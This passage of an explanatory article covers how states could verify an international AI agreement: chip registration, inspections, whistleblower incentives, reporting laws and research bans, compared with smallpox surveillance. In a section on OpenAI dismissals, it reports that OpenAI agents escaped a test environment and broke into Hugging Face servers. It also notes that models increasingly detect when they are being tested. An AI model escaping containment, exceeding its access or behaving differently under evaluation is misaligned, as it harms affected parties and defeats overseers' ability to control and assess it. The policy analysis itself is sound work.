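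The limit of 16 accompanies a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On optimistic assumptions, including faster 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to perform that many operations. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues would register sites above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the rest.

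They also rate how useful various methods would be to foreign inspectors checking that a country had declared everything:

| Method | 10,000 H100e or more | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | No | No | No |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
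| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |

These ratings are untested judgements by people who favour the agreement. If the ratings are right, the search for a cluster of 100 chips would depend on paperwork, informants and visits. Sales records would have to be much better than those that let smugglers take hundreds of thousands of chips to China.

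Governments could also pay chip owners to come forward, much as Somalia paid for reports of rashes. The draft suggests buying the chips, including broken ones, or subsidising electricity for owners who move theirs into monitored buildings. At the 2025 price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, roughly 4% of what Arnold expected the largest data center operators to spend in 2026. Such an offer might tempt a smuggler's customers, but probably not a state that had hidden its chips.

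A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other states could presume a violation if a country refused to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

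The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which is enough to follow up good tips but not to search a large country for small sites. States may be reluctant to use even those 20. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

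### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues examine how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is an easier task than finding clusters of 16 chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners were telling the truth about known data centers and that nobody had a large hidden one.

Three of the six layers of evidence use technology. Security features inside a chip could log what it runs. Taps on the cables between chips could record the data passing through them, for comparison with the owner's declaration. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much work the chips have done, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on a computer both sides trust.

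The third of these amounts to bookkeeping, and small errors matter. Suppose the operator of a data center with 10,000 H100s can account for 98% of its chips' time. The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 200 chips running constantly. Those 200 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, in about two months, on the same optimistic assumptions under which 16 H100s would take two years.

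The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think these could help with every part of the task, including the search for hidden data centers, where taps and meters are of little use.

The authors call the six layers largely independent and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. If three methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a project, and their failures were unrelated, they would together have an 87.5% chance. But a small team of loyal staff could defeat both informants and interviews, and might give spies little to work with. The combined chance could then be little better than 50%.

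### People who know about a project

Smallpox searchers could ask anyone in a village about a rash. A covert AI project would be visible mainly to its own staff and suppliers, so informants would have to come from a much smaller group. If N people know about the project and each has a probability p of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

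If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. It is also 18% with 200 people if fear or careful recruitment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%. Informants therefore become less useful as projects shrink, although Scher and colleagues rate them very useful at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

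To raise p, the draft agreement would forbid retaliation, void any confidentiality contract that stopped someone reporting a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher's paper on research restrictions also raises the possibility of large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

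Somalia's reward of 200 shillings could be small because a villager who reported a neighbour's rash usually risked little. An AI researcher who became an informant could lose their career, and one inside a secret state project could go to prison. Scher and colleagues left financial rewards out of the main text of their draft, partly because a government might regard them as payment for disloyalty.

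Someone would also have to sort true reports from false ones, as the smallpox campaign did with its rumour registers and laboratory tests. The draft agreement provides for a division to collect tips. Inspectors who visited a reported site would know at once whether it was a data center, but a report that colleagues were working on a forbidden method would be harder to check.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

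Contact with outside evaluators can be contentious even when the company invited them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

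OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out."

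Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

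Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company with valuable models needs rules about what its staff share, and METR's involvement doesn't show that the three followed them. But whichever account is true, the dispute may lead other employees to say less to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations are allowed.

### Duties to report

A legal duty to report can make disclosure depend less on an employee's courage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first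 violation.

Disease reporting is faster. WHO's International Health Regulations require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a case of smallpox. In the 15 days that California allows, some of the people a smallpox patient infected could develop rashes.

Who has to report matters as much as the deadline. Notifiable-disease laws usually require the doctor or laboratory that finds the disease to report it, so the system doesn't depend on patients reporting themselves. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The two AI laws require developers to report on themselves. These laws could reveal incidents at known companies sooner, but a covert developer would be unlikely to file a report, and New York's law wouldn't cover a secret state project because it has no annual revenue.

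Independent checks would make self-reporting more reliable. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a stronger law that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

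Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed permanent inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators with a similar legal right to be inside AI laboratories could learn about models before release and, unlike METR, wouldn't need a new invitation for each study. They would still work only at laboratories the government knew about.

### Limits on research

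Limits on chips become less effective if algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to rule out the same capability. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and distributed training that could evade monitoring. They would still allow work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

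This kind of research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett found that researchers had used less than the equivalent of 8 H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the draft agreement would not require owners to register them.

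His paper lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for covert projects, 12 for organisations that have declared themselves and five for monitored chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. He thinks informants and intelligence agencies would be most effective against covert projects. At declared laboratories he prefers automated code reviews, which could report a suspected violation without showing inspectors the rest of a company's work.

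Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that invents a method on eight hidden chips might still need a monitored data center to train a large model with it. Inspectors there could compare the training code with a list of approved methods and investigate anything new. They would miss the method if the team trained the model at a large hidden site of its own.

Investigators could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If an agreement has frozen both computing and research, a model that is better than expected suggests that somebody has broken the rules. As with virus in a sewage sample, investigators would know that there was something to find but not who was responsible. The method works only if they can get hold of the model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

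Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for a large inspectorate to follow. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. This figure is speculative and applies more to people who fear punishment than to states that organise the work themselves.

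If AI systems can do the research, a project needs fewer people, so there are fewer who might talk. A model with a trillion weights fits on 16 H100s, so its owner could run it on the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered. Scher thinks AI will probably do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and he considers secret data centers the hardest problem for such a ban.

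Critics can also object to policing ideas at all. A new training method may be short enough to remember or explain in conversation, and officials would have to decide which mathematics was dangerous before anyone knew where it led. The United States treated some cryptography as a weapon until 1996, and it still treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents but acknowledge that the constitutional status of the nuclear rule is unresolved. They say they are not excited about restricting research but defend it as necessary, because otherwise monitoring might have to extend to home computers.

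### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

A register of small clusters would affect many universities and companies that have never trained a frontier model. Some would have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues compare this remote use to ordinary cloud computing, but they accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and mean giving up useful AI capabilities. In the United States, owners whose chips the government seized would have a constitutional claim to compensation.

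Monitoring would also expose trade secrets and private lives. Scher's list includes software that records what researchers do on their work devices, secured rooms where phones are banned, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening staff. He warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large projects, which protects smaller organisations but leaves small clusters unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse its new powers, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

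States would guard military sites most closely. The draft agreement allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, which might make it acceptable to armed forces. But a government that wanted to cheat could do so at one of these facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence inside military sites, and they hope that informants will make up for the missing intelligence.

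### What governments could use now

Intelligence agencies, satellites, manufacturers' sales records, American export controls and California's reporting rules already exist. Governments could add rewards, asylum and interviews without inventing anything. Physical inspections are possible now, but only with the host's consent.

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features and external devices to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, and that work must begin well before an agreement on some of them, such as secure add-on processors and computers both sides can trust. The worldwide register, the challenge inspections and the research ban remain proposals, and the people who proposed them say the political will to adopt them does not yet exist.
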